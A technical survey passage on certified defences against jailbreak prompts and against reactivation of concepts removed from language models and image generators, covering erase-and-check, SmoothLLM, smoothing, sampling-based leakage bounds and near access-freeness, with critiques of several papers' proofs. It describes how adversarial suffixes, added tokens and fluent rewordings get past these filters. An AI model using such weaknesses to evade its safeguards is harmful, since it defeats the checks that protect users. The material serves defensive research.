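Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Certified accuracy was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller network they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests held out of training. Without erasing, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate from 100% to zero.

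The 100% figure warrants some caution because the other 400 requests in AdvBench were used to train and tune the filter, and the collection contains close variants, such as two differently worded requests for bomb-making instructions. Even for requests drawn at random from the same source, 120 detections out of 120 show with 95% confidence only that the filter catches at least 97.5%. The work dates from September 2023, with a conference version in 2024, and both filters are weak by late-2026 standards. A better filter would raise the certified accuracy without changing the proof.

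### Counting the checks

The same argument applies to tokens added elsewhere, as long as the procedure tries every set of positions they might occupy. The table gives the number of strings to check for a received prompt of 50 tokens, including any the attacker added.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Strings to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20 in one block, anywhere | 811 |
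| Up to 3, anywhere | 20,876 |
| Up to 6, anywhere | 18,260,636 |

The third figure is the number of ways to erase zero, one, two or three tokens out of 50:

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876

On a single graphics processor, the DistilBERT version averaged 0.3 seconds per prompt for up to two tokens anywhere, 4.6 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six. The test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens.

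Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the erased strings. This version still caught more than 90% of the prompts one attack produced, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt. But it has no certificate, because it may skip the one string the proof depends on.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags each harmless string with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of blocking a harmless prompt after *n* checks is

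1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1%, the chance of at least one mistake is 2% for 21 checks, 56% for 811 and almost 100% for 20,876. To keep that chance below 1% with 20,876 checks, the filter could make only about one mistake in 2 million strings.

Actual filters do much better than this because the strings overlap and the filter tends to judge them alike. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, about 97% of harmless prompts passed the Llama 2 version and 98% passed the DistilBERT version. With up to six erased anywhere, the DistilBERT version blocked one of 120. Unlike the Llama 2 version, it was trained on shortened versions of harmless prompts, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the number of checks grew. The test prompts were also easy and included questions about solar energy and Marie Curie.

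Prompts closer to the forbidden topic can cause false alarms that no filter could avoid. If the filter flags "how to make a bomb", the procedure must also block "how to make a bomb shelter", because the second prompt is the first with a word added. Similarly, a guard that blocks "a portrait of Taylor Swift" would also block "a portrait of Taylor Swift's cat".

A majority vote over the erased strings would cause fewer false alarms, but Kumar and colleagues show that it could certify against at most *d*/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check gets a stronger guarantee by rejecting a prompt if even one string is flagged. It can use this stricter rule because nobody needs a proof that harmless prompts will get through.

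### Voting on the model's answers

Erase-and-check does not examine the model's answers. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), published a month later, introduces a method that does. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on every copy. A judge then decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the harmless ones.

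An automated attack can find, by trial and error, a string of apparent gibberish to add to the end of a prompt. Changing 10% of the characters in this suffix usually stops the attack from working. Based on this observation, the certificate assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least *k* of the suffix's characters change and succeeds whenever fewer do.

Let the prompt have *m* characters, of which the last *s* are the attacker's, and let SmoothLLM change M characters in each copy. The chance that exactly *i* of the changes fall in the suffix is

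Pr[i] = C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

Adding this up for every *i* from *k* upwards gives α, the chance that one copy produces a harmless answer. (The full formula makes a small correction for random characters that happen to match the originals. As printed in the paper, it also has C(M, i) where C(s, i) belongs.) The chance that the vote comes out harmless is then

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

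For example, for a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changes per copy and k = 6, α is about 98%. With ten copies, the vote fails less than once in 10 million attempts.

Whether that figure means anything depends on the assumption. In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests and two published attacks. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes but declined gradually. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

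success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives about 30% with no changes and 4.4% with six, and never falls below 1.3%.

They therefore propose a weaker assumption: once at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. The chance of a harmless answer from one copy is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[at least k changes fall in the suffix]

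In their worked case, a company wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve gives k = 6, and they recommend ten copies. For the example prompt above, α is at least 92.9%, so by the formula two copies would already give a 99.5% success rate, and ten would give 99.998%.

However, the formula requires an ε that holds for each suffix, while the fitted curve is an average over many. If 5% of suffixes survived any change and the other 95% never did, the average success rate after six changes would again be 5%, but the vote would fail for one suffix in 20, no matter how many copies it used. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one, but a later attack could find suffixes that survive more changes.

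An auditor can test the condition for erase-and-check in advance, because it concerns a harmful prompt that she already has. The condition for SmoothLLM concerns a suffix that nobody has seen yet, so its result is a prediction about attacks similar to the measured ones rather than a bound over a stated set of prompts.

SmoothLLM also requires N answers for each request, and the changed characters make the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

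### Replacing tokens

Erase-and-check covers only added tokens. If an attacker replaces a word of P, erasing can no longer recover P. The auditor could extend the guarantee by testing whether the filter also flags P with any one or two tokens missing. If it does, the version of the procedure that erases tokens anywhere also detects P with up to two tokens replaced, because erasing the new tokens leaves a string that the filter flags. For a 10-token prompt, that means testing 56 strings. But the filter would then have to flag "a painting by" with the name missing, so it would block many ordinary requests.

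*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) handles replacements by smoothing a detector that reads the prompt. The method replaces each token, with probability β, with either a blank or a random token. A language model then repairs the damaged text, and the detector classifies the result. Let g(*x*) be the probability that the detector flags a damaged and repaired copy of the prompt *x*. The guard blocks *x* if g(*x*) reaches a threshold τ.

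Suppose an attacker replaces *r* tokens of *x* to make *x′*. Whenever the program happens to blank out all *r* positions, the damaged copies of the two prompts are identical, so the detector treats them the same. This happens with probability βʳ. In the worst case, the detector flags none of the other copies of *x′*, so

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βʳ)

This bound is the discrete counterpart of the one for Gaussian noise on an embedding. Using random tokens instead of blanks adds cases to the calculation, but the result is nearly the same for a large vocabulary.

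Suppose β = 0.1 and the detector flags 99.5% of the copies of a harmful prompt. After two replacements, the bound guarantees only that the detector will flag at least 0.5% of the copies. The guard therefore needs a threshold of 0.5% or less, so it must block a prompt even if only one copy in 200 is flagged. This is practical only if the detector almost never flags copies of ordinary requests. The paper used very cautious detectors, but they raised no false alarms on a standard set of ordinary requests.

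On AdvBench, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens with GPT-4o as the detector and 1.54 with Llama 3 8B. For text added at the end, it covered an average of 6.41 tokens with Llama 3 8B and β = 0.25, while the attacks in the paper's tests added 20 tokens.

A better proof could not improve the first figure much. If replacing K words can make a harmful request harmless, an accurate detector cannot flag every prompt within K replacements, so the radius is at most K − 1. The paper's average limit for AdvBench is 2.12.

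For concept removal, the limit on replaced words can easily be zero, because replacing one word turns "a painting by Rembrandt" into "a painting by Monet", which an accurate detector should allow. The detector should still flag the misspelling "a painting by Rembrant", but a certificate that counts replaced words treats both edits alike, since each changes one word.

### Larger radii and their proofs

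Two papers from 2026 report larger radii, but their proofs do not support them.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Certified Semantic Smoothing, which lets the model attend to only a random selection of the prompt's tokens but always leaves the developer's instructions visible. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decide from these incomplete prompts whether to refuse, and took a majority vote over 100,000 random selections. The certificate is supposed to show that the decision stays the same after up to R token changes. The paper reports an average R of 14.6 under one attack when 70% of the tokens are kept.

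Let ρ be the probability that none of the changed tokens is among those kept. For a prompt with *n* tokens, of which the model sees *k*,

ρ = C(n − R, k) / C(n, k)

The changes can affect only the remaining share of the votes, 1 − ρ. In the worst case, they move that whole share from the winning decision to the other. The winner's lead must therefore be greater than 2(1 − ρ), which is the condition derived in the paper's proof. But the theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, and the algorithm uses this weaker condition.

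With 70% of the tokens kept, a single changed token stays hidden with probability 0.3. The correct condition then requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible because even a unanimous vote has a lead of 1. So the method cannot certify a single change at this setting. The mistaken condition does not explain the 14.6 either, because at the paper's 99.9% confidence level, 100,000 unanimous votes would satisfy it for at most seven changes.

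The next table compares the median radius that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius that the correct condition allows for a prompt of any length. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing would score 25%.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
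| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The method may still work well in practice. With 70% of the tokens kept, it reduced the success rate of one attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, a measurement that does not depend on the theorem. But a proof is available only when the model receives less than half of the prompt.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method that replaces words with synonyms instead of hiding them. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, groups them by meaning and keeps the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 then classifies each copy, and the method outputs the most common label. Wang, Jin and colleagues claim, with 95% confidence, that this label stays the same after up to R word substitutions. The average R was 1.58 for film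 reviews, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

The required lead is 2γ(1 − ρ), which is the correct requirement for hidden tokens, 2(1 − ρ), multiplied by γ. The factor γ is between 0 and 1 and represents how well the synonyms preserve the meaning. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, so a certificate requires a proof that the chosen value holds for every substitution the attacker might make.

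Even γ = 1 may be too low. The formula treats a replaced word as hidden, but a synonym reveals much about the word it replaced. If an attacker changes "good" to "terrible", the copies of the edited prompt will contain synonyms of "terrible" and may never coincide with the copies of the original.

Wang and colleagues also count R on the shortened text. But an attacker edits the full text, and one change there could alter which words the shortening keeps. Their radii are therefore better read as estimates of stability under synonym changes than as proved bounds.

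### Guarding a removed concept

Of these methods, erase-and-check is the easiest to apply to concept removal. A developer could collect prompts known to bring the concept back and train a filter to flag them. Erase-and-check would then stop every version of a flagged prompt with up to *d* added tokens before it reached the generator. The leakage probability for those prompts is zero, because the generator produces nothing.

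Image generators take short prompts, which keeps the number of checks low. With a limit of 75 tokens, at most 75 checks cover every text that anyone could add at the end.

But such a guarantee can be perfect and still protect very little. Suppose the filter flags only the exact words "Van Gogh", and the procedure may erase any number of tokens. It then blocks every prompt that contains those two words in that order, whatever other words surround or separate them. A program can test for this directly, without checking each shortened version of the prompt. The procedure therefore amounts to an ordinary blocklist. Its guarantee is absolute, but it doesn't block a prompt that describes Van Gogh without naming him, such as "swirling stars by the Dutchman who cut off his ear".

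The proof also does not depend on the generator, so the certificate would hold equally well with the filter in front of the original model, which can still paint a Van Gogh on request. The certificate is therefore no evidence that the edited model has lost the concept. Like noise on the embedding, the filter suits only models that run on a company's own servers.

Smoothing with blanked tokens could in principle give a bound on the generator itself. The program would blank out each token of the prompt with probability β and make one picture from what is left. If g(p) is the leakage probability for the prompt *p*, then after *r* replacements it is at most

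g(p′) ≤ g(p) + 1 − βʳ

To keep this below 1% for a single replaced token, β would have to be above 0.99. The generator would then receive fewer than one token in 100, and most pictures would be unrelated to the request.

This problem is smaller with Gaussian noise, because a small change to the embedding changes the noisy copies only slightly. With text, any copy that contains the new token shows the whole change. A detector can tolerate this because it can block a prompt when only a few copies look suspicious, but a bound on leakage must account for every copy that contains the new token.

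None of these guarantees covers rewordings, including indirect descriptions and translations, because no practical number of edits covers them. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited jailbreak defences in *Breaking the Assumptions* and found that neither SmoothLLM nor erase-and-check consistently protected against fluently worded attacks, which do not meet the conditions of either proof. The developer can add known paraphrases and translations to the list, which extends the guarantee to edits of each one. An attacker then needs a wording that is not on the list and that the filter does not recognise.

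## Bounding leakage by random sampling

A text filter's certificate holds for any generator, so it doesn't describe the edited model itself. To test that model, an auditor can run it many times on randomly drawn inputs, count the leaks and use the count to calculate an upper bound on the leak rate. This works for models of any size and needs no access to the weights. But the bound covers only the average leak rate over the distribution the inputs were drawn from, and it holds with a stated confidence, not certainty.

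### From a count to a bound

Suppose the edited model leaks *x* times in *n* independent runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the value B that solves

Σ C(n, j) · Bʲ · (1 − B)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summed over j from 0 to x

The left side is the chance of seeing *x* leaks or fewer if the true leakage probability were B. Any higher probability would make such a low count even less likely, so the auditor can rule it out with confidence 1 − α. When no run leaks, the equation reduces to B = 1 − α^(1/n), the formula used to calculate the 4,603 clean pictures needed for a smoothed model.

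Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

true average ≤ observed average + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

It also covers scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals, and it allows the leakage probability to differ from run to run. However, its margin is wide when leaks are rare. The table gives upper bounds for 1,024 runs at 99% confidence. The last column uses the ordinary error bar, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve.

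| Leaks in 1,024 runs | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding | Ordinary error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

When a test finds no leaks, which is the most important case for a certificate, the ordinary error bar has zero width, as if the test had proved that the model never leaks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that error bars of this kind, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time. They consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious for ordinary benchmarks and prefer narrower intervals. But one of these, the Wilson interval, is only approximate, and a certificate needs a bound whose chance of being wrong is provably below α.

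### Repeated answers to one prompt

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied the Clopper-Pearson bound to edited language models. They drew 1,024 answers to each question and checked each one for a leak. If none leaks, the leakage probability for that question is at most 0.45%, with 99% confidence.

Most earlier tests of edited language models used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer. Scholten and colleagues compared greedy decoding with random sampling on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the edit appeared to have worked. With random sampling, the upper bound on leakage was above 10% for 38%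 of the questions. Although a high upper bound alone does not prove that a model leaks, a bound above 10% with 1,024 answers requires about 80 leaks, so the model leaked in at least about one in 13 of its answers to those questions.

When an answer can leak part of the information, Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that it reveals more than a share *x*. They add a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the observed fraction of such answers. This margin is the same as Hoeffding's and equals 4.7 percentage points for 1,024 answers. The bound holds for every *x* at once, so the auditor may choose the threshold after seeing the results.

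These guarantees apply to one prompt and one set of sampling rules. The tests used a top-p of 0.9, meaning the model chose only among the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that when they lowered top-p to 0.2, extra attempts produced hardly any more leaks, even when they raised the temperature, the model's other main control on randomness. With top-p at 1, leaks became more frequent even at a low temperature. A bound measured at 0.9 is therefore not guaranteed to hold for the same model at 1, and anyone who runs the model themselves can change the setting.

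The paper's main subject is what happens when a user keeps asking. Its measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the worst of *k* answers. With a detector that returns yes or no, this is the chance of at least one leak in *k* tries. For a question with *c* leaks among *n* answers, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* include a leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues used 200 answers per question. The table gives results for TOFU, a test in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget 20 of them. The model was the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, with both settings at 1.

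| Model | 1 try | 8 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO, a widely used fine-tuning method | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

If NPO left every question with the same 20.6% chance of leaking, at least one of eight tries would succeed 84% of the time, and at least one of 128 tries almost always. The measured rates are much lower because some questions leak easily and others hardly ever do.

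The retrained model never saw the invented authors, yet the automatic judge found the right answer in 62.2% of its 128-try attempts. Those successes must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge, so much of NPO's 74.5% may be too. RULE repeatedly samples the model's answers, finds those that leak and trains against them. The resulting model scores far below one that never had the information, which suggests that RULE teaches it to avoid the right answers as well as to forget them. That may be fine for someone who only wants the content never to appear.

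Reisizadeh and colleagues criticise the earlier method for measuring leaks one answer at a time. For a single prompt, though, the auditor can easily convert the bound. If no answer among 1,024 leaks, the chance of at least one leak in 128 further tries is at most

1 − (1 − 0.0045)¹²⁸ ≈ 44%

To lower this to 1%, she would need about 58,700 answers without a leak. Leak@k cannot replace this calculation because it is an estimate, not a bound. If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate is zero for every *k*.

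Sampling also has trouble showing that a rare leak exists. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound that needs no confidence level. They asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and let each method generate only 1,000 tokens in total. In one setting, random sampling found nothing harmful and put the probability between zero and 4.9%. The search found harmful answers with a combined probability of at least 1 in 1.7 million, which is tiny but disproves any claim that the model can never give such an answer.

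### Sampling the prompts too

An auditor who wants to cover more than one prompt can also draw the prompts at random. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with 300 prompts per task. They used their program, BEAVER, to determine whether the model was risky on each prompt, then computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. BEAVER's bounds for each prompt are certain, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

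An early step for image generators was *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which tests the effect of random typing errors in prompts. The method alters characters in a prompt, generates pictures from the original and altered versions, and tests statistically whether the altered prompt's pictures match the original description less well. It bounds the share of random alterations that make no detectable difference. For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with errors in 10% of the words, 347 of 400 alterations had no detectable effect.

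ProTIP deals with a mistake that any auditor could make. Ordinary bounds assume that she fixed the number of runs in advance. If she checks the bound after every run and stops as soon as it looks good enough, she gives luck many chances to mislead her. ProTIP uses a wider margin that stays valid however often she looks:

√((0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ)/1.8) / n)

where σ is the permitted chance of error. After 100 alterations at 95% confidence, this margin is 0.24, about twice Hoeffding's 0.12.

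Zhang and colleagues report that testing 70 to 100 alterations was enough to show that at least 80% of alterations make no difference. Their formula does not support this if its logarithms are natural, as is usual in such bounds. The margin after 100 alterations is then above 0.2 at any confidence level, so the test could not establish 80% even if none of the 100 made a difference. Establishing it at 95% confidence would take at least 146 alterations. Base-10 logarithms would give counts close to the reported ones, which may explain the discrepancy.

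ProTIP cannot certify concept removal as it stands, because it tests whether changing a prompt changes the pictures, not whether removed content returns. A model edited to remove Van Gogh's style would count as perfectly robust if it produced a Van Gogh for both the original prompt and the altered one.

### A certificate for edited image generators

Mansi and colleagues built the first sampling certificate for reactivation in edited image generators. It bounds the average leakage probability on line segments through the embeddings of several hundred prompts that involve the removed concept.

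The method uses three logistic regressions, simple classifiers that each separate two groups with one flat boundary. The first, a probe, learns to tell prompts with the concept from neutral ones, and the direction *d* that separates them becomes the steering direction. The second, an embedding detector, classifies whether an embedding still encodes the concept. The third is a picture detector. Each has its own set of 800 prompts with the concept and 800 neutral ones, and the picture detector trains on pictures made from its set.

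The certificate then takes four measurements:

1. Steer each prompt's embedding *x* to x − s · (x · d) · d, with a random distance *s*, and record the share *a* of steered embeddings in which the embedding detector no longer finds the concept.
2. Generate pictures from the embeddings that still encode the concept, with fresh starting noise each time, and record the share *b* that the picture detector flags.
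3. Measure the embedding detector's error rate, e₁, on labelled embeddings.
4. Measure the picture detector's error rate, e₂, on labelled pictures.

To combine them, the proof splits the leaks according to whether steering kept the concept in the embedding:

Pr[leak] = Pr[lost] · Pr[leak | lost] + Pr[kept] · Pr[leak | kept]

No pictures come from embeddings that lost the concept, so the proof assumes the worst and sets Pr[leak | lost] to 1. It also replaces Pr[kept] by 1, which leaves

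Pr[leak] ≤ Pr[lost] + Pr[leak | kept]

The detectors' verdicts can differ from the truth by at most their error rates, and each of the four measurements needs a Hoeffding margin. The theorem adds everything up:

average leakage ≤ a + b + e₁ + e₂ + the four margins

Each margin may fail with a small probability, and the total chance of error is at most the sum of these probabilities.

### A worked example

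Mansi and colleagues work through the calculation for violence in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, before any edit. They allow a 1% chance of error overall and divide it among the measurements. For the two that involve only embeddings, they want a margin of 0.005 with a 0.1% chance of error, so Hoeffding's inequality requires

ln(1,000) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 138,156 samples

Pictures cost more, so they accept a margin of 0.015 with a 0.4% chance of error, which requires 12,270. The results were as follows.

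| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Embeddings that lost the concept (*a*) | 0.268 |
| Pictures flagged as violent (*b*) | 0.158 |
| Errors of the embedding detector (e₁) | 0.134 |
| Errors of the picture detector (e₂) | 0.137 |
| Four sampling margins | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.737 |

The first two lines add up to 0.426 and the others to 0.311, so with 99% confidence, the average leakage probability is at most 73.7%.

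The bound is high, as expected for an unedited model, but only 0.158 of it comes from pictures that the detector classified as violent. The largest part, 0.268, comes from embeddings that no longer encoded violence, each counted as if it had produced a violent picture. An auditor could avoid this by restricting the claim to embeddings that the embedding detector accepts. She would then need only the picture measurements, which give a bound of 0.158 + 0.137 + 0.030 = 0.325. Detector errors make up 0.271 of the published total, and more samples would not reduce them. Unlimited sampling would lower the bound only from 73.7% to 69.7%.

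### Results for six removal methods

The main experiment covered ten art styles, three kinds of unsafe content (hate, sexual content and violence) and ten celebrities. Mansi and colleagues removed these concepts one at a time from SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, using six methods. The methods were ESD, UCE, MACE, CA (which fine-tunes the model), SSD (which weakens the weights most important to the concept) and CoGFD (which separates the features of combined concepts). They ran three published attacks on SD-Turbo and two of those on SDXL-Turbo.

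Each cell in the table gives the average certified bound, followed by the success rate of the strongest attack, both in per cent.

| Method | SD-Turbo: styles | SD-Turbo: unsafe | SD-Turbo: celebrities | SDXL-Turbo: styles | SDXL-Turbo: unsafe | SDXL-Turbo: celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 39.5 / 38.4 | 28.9 / 27.9 | 10.5 / 6.9 | 29.9 / 23.1 | 16.8 / 15.7 | 31.9 / 16.7 |
| ESD | 63.7 / 60.0 | 20.8 / 19.4 | 55.2 / 40.0 | 28.2 / 11.4 | 54.6 / 20.1 | 54.2 / 10.8 |
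| MACE | 42.7 / 50.2 | 21.9 / 25.0 | 53.6 / 15.0 | 50.1 / 10.8 | 32.5 / 36.9 | 21.3 / 11.2 |
| SSD | 54.6 / 38.3 | 71.1 / 46.7 | 65.2 / 13.3 | 46.6 / 43.9 | 69.9 / 42.7 | 54.2 / 25.2 |
| UCE | 5.1 / 2.5 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 5.3 / 3.4 | 25.9 / 20.4 | 30.9 / 30.8 | 50.8 / 31.2 |
| CoGFD | 8.2 / 5.4 | 19.5 / 18.9 | 9.5 / 8.6 | 15.1 / 15.3 | 48.0 / 46.6 | 31.7 / 25.5 |

No method has a low bound in every setting. UCE has the lowest bound in the table, 5.1% for art styles on SD-Turbo, but its bound is 25.9% for the same styles on SDXL-Turbo and 49.2% for unsafe content on SD-Turbo. Most of the bounds would be of little use to someone who has to promise that a concept is gone.

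The bound is higher than the leakage found by any attack in 32 of the 36 cases. Mansi and colleagues conclude that attacks can seriously underestimate the remaining leakage, citing celebrities removed with SSD, where the bound was 65.2% and the strongest attack reached 13.3%. But a high upper bound does not show that a model leaks. In the worked example, the bound was more than four times the share of pictures that the detector flagged. Some of the gap for SSD may also arise because the bound exceeds the flagged share, but the paper does not split the bounds in its main table into their parts.

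These are also averages over several concepts. If each of ten bounds has 99% confidence, their average bounds the average leakage of the ten concepts with a guaranteed confidence of only 90%. It does not limit the leakage of any single style or celebrity.

### Which embeddings count

The theorem concerns an average over a distribution, so its meaning depends on where the samples lie. For each prompt, Mansi and colleagues draw steering distances near the point where the embedding detector starts or stops detecting the concept. Many of the sampled embeddings therefore encode the concept only weakly, whereas an attacker has no reason to stay near that point. Such embeddings may well leak less often than the plain prompt "a painting by Van Gogh", although the paper presents steering as a probe of the worst case.

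The certificate is therefore a claim about an average, with a stated confidence, and cannot support the per-prompt claim. The segments also run in one learned direction in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions or more, so most small changes to a prompt's embedding move it off the segments.

### 138,156 samples from 600 prompts

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but the main experiment had only 600 test prompts for each concept, so each prompt was used for about 230 steered embeddings. Mansi and colleagues argue that reusing prompts is legitimate because every sample uses a new random distance, every picture uses new noise, and the inequality does not require the samples to have the same distribution.

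That is correct for a claim about those 600 prompts, because the random distances are independent once the prompts are fixed. But a user will type a different prompt, and a claim about new prompts must also account for chance in the choice of the 600. Samples from the same prompt then tend to give similar results. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always leaks or never does, 230 samples from one prompt contain no more information than one.

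Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent when testing language models. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, correct error bars were about three times as wide as those that ignored the grouping.

An auditor can allow for this by averaging the results for each prompt and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the averages. The worked example used 714 prompts, so the margins would grow from 0.005 to 0.070 for the embedding measurements and from 0.015 to 0.062 for the picture measurements. The four margins would total 0.263 instead of 0.040, and the bound would rise from 73.7% to about 96%. More samples from the same prompts would not lower the bound.

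Even then, the auditor would have to treat the 714 prompts as a random sample of the prompts she wants to cover. For art styles and celebrities, Mansi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase templates such as "An image of [name]". The certificate applies to prompts produced this way, which may differ a good deal from what users type.

### Are the lowest bounds complete?

Under the theorem, every bound includes both detectors' error rates and the four margins. On SD-Turbo, the paper gives an accuracy of 94.2% for the embedding detector and 93.1% for the picture detector, so their error rates add up to 12.7%. The margins add 4.0%, so the bound should be at least 16.7% even if steering always kept the concept and no picture ever showed it. Yet five of the SD-Turbo bounds are lower, including UCE's 5.1% and 5.3%. On SDXL-Turbo, the minimum is 16.4%, but CoGFD's bound for art styles is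 15.1%.

This may have an innocent explanation, because the accuracies are overall figures and the detectors may be nearly perfect for some styles and celebrities. But the margins alone take up 4.0 of UCE's 5.1 percentage points, leaving 1.1 to cover both error rates, every flagged picture and every embedding that lost the concept. The method samples near the point where the embedding detector's classification changes, so it would probably lose the concept quite often, as it did 26.8% of the time in the worked example.

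It seems more likely that the table leaves out some of the terms. UCE's bound for art styles should be about 18% if the table omits only the detector errors, and about 22% if it also omits the margins. Anyone relying on one of these bounds should ask for its individual terms.

### When an attack exceeds the bound

In four of the 36 cases, three with MACE and one with CoGFD, an attack succeeded more often than the certificate seems to allow. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem bounds an average over the segments, while an attack can search for the embeddings on the segments that leak or use embeddings outside them.

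Mansi and colleagues blame garbled prompts that lie off the segments and suggest adding such prompts to the probe's training data. They also note that the averages for unsafe content cover only three concepts, so one unusual result can shift them. The set-ups may also have differed. The certificate's pictures took four denoising steps without guidance, whereas P4D, the attack that reached 50.2% on art styles removed with MACE, searched for its prompts with 25 steps and strong guidance. If its final pictures also used those settings, the attack and the certificate tested the model under different settings.

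The missing terms could also explain the numbers. The largest gap is 7.5 percentage points, and the detector errors add up to more than 12 points on each model. If the table omitted these errors, adding them back would raise all four bounds above the attack results.

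## Guarantees for every prompt from a model that never saw the content

Random sampling bounds only the average leakage, so an attacker can still look for a leaking prompt that the sample missed. Other methods address this with a guide model, a second model trained without the forbidden content. The system withholds any answer to which the main model gives a far higher probability than the guide model does. The resulting bounds hold for every prompt, not just those within a certain radius.

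### Near access-freeness

The idea comes from copyright law. In the United States, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a condition on probabilities. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model gives the output *y* for the prompt *x*, and let safe(y | x) be the same probability for a model trained without a particular work. The first model is *k*-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt and every output,

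p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y | x)

The number *k* is measured in bits. At k = 0 the two models are identical, and each further bit doubles the amount by which the first model may exceed the safe one. Adding up the inequality over any set E of outputs gives

p(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(E | x)

E could be the set of all pictures in Van Gogh's style. If the safe model produces one of them 0.1% of the time for some prompt and k = 3, the first model does so at most 0.8% of the time. The bound is relative to the safe model's probability, so a prompt that carries the content can make it large.

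To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one part, and train a model on each. They then combine the two models, q₁ and q₂:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *k* for that prompt is at most log₂(1/Z(x)). Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised work half of the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither can produce the other's work, so the minimum of their probabilities is zero for both works, and the combined model never copies either. Z(x) is then ½, which gives a *k* of 1 bit.

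A concept is harder to isolate than a single work. Vyas and colleagues protect individual works because copyright does not cover style. To extend this protection to a style, a developer would have to put every picture in that style into the same part of the data.

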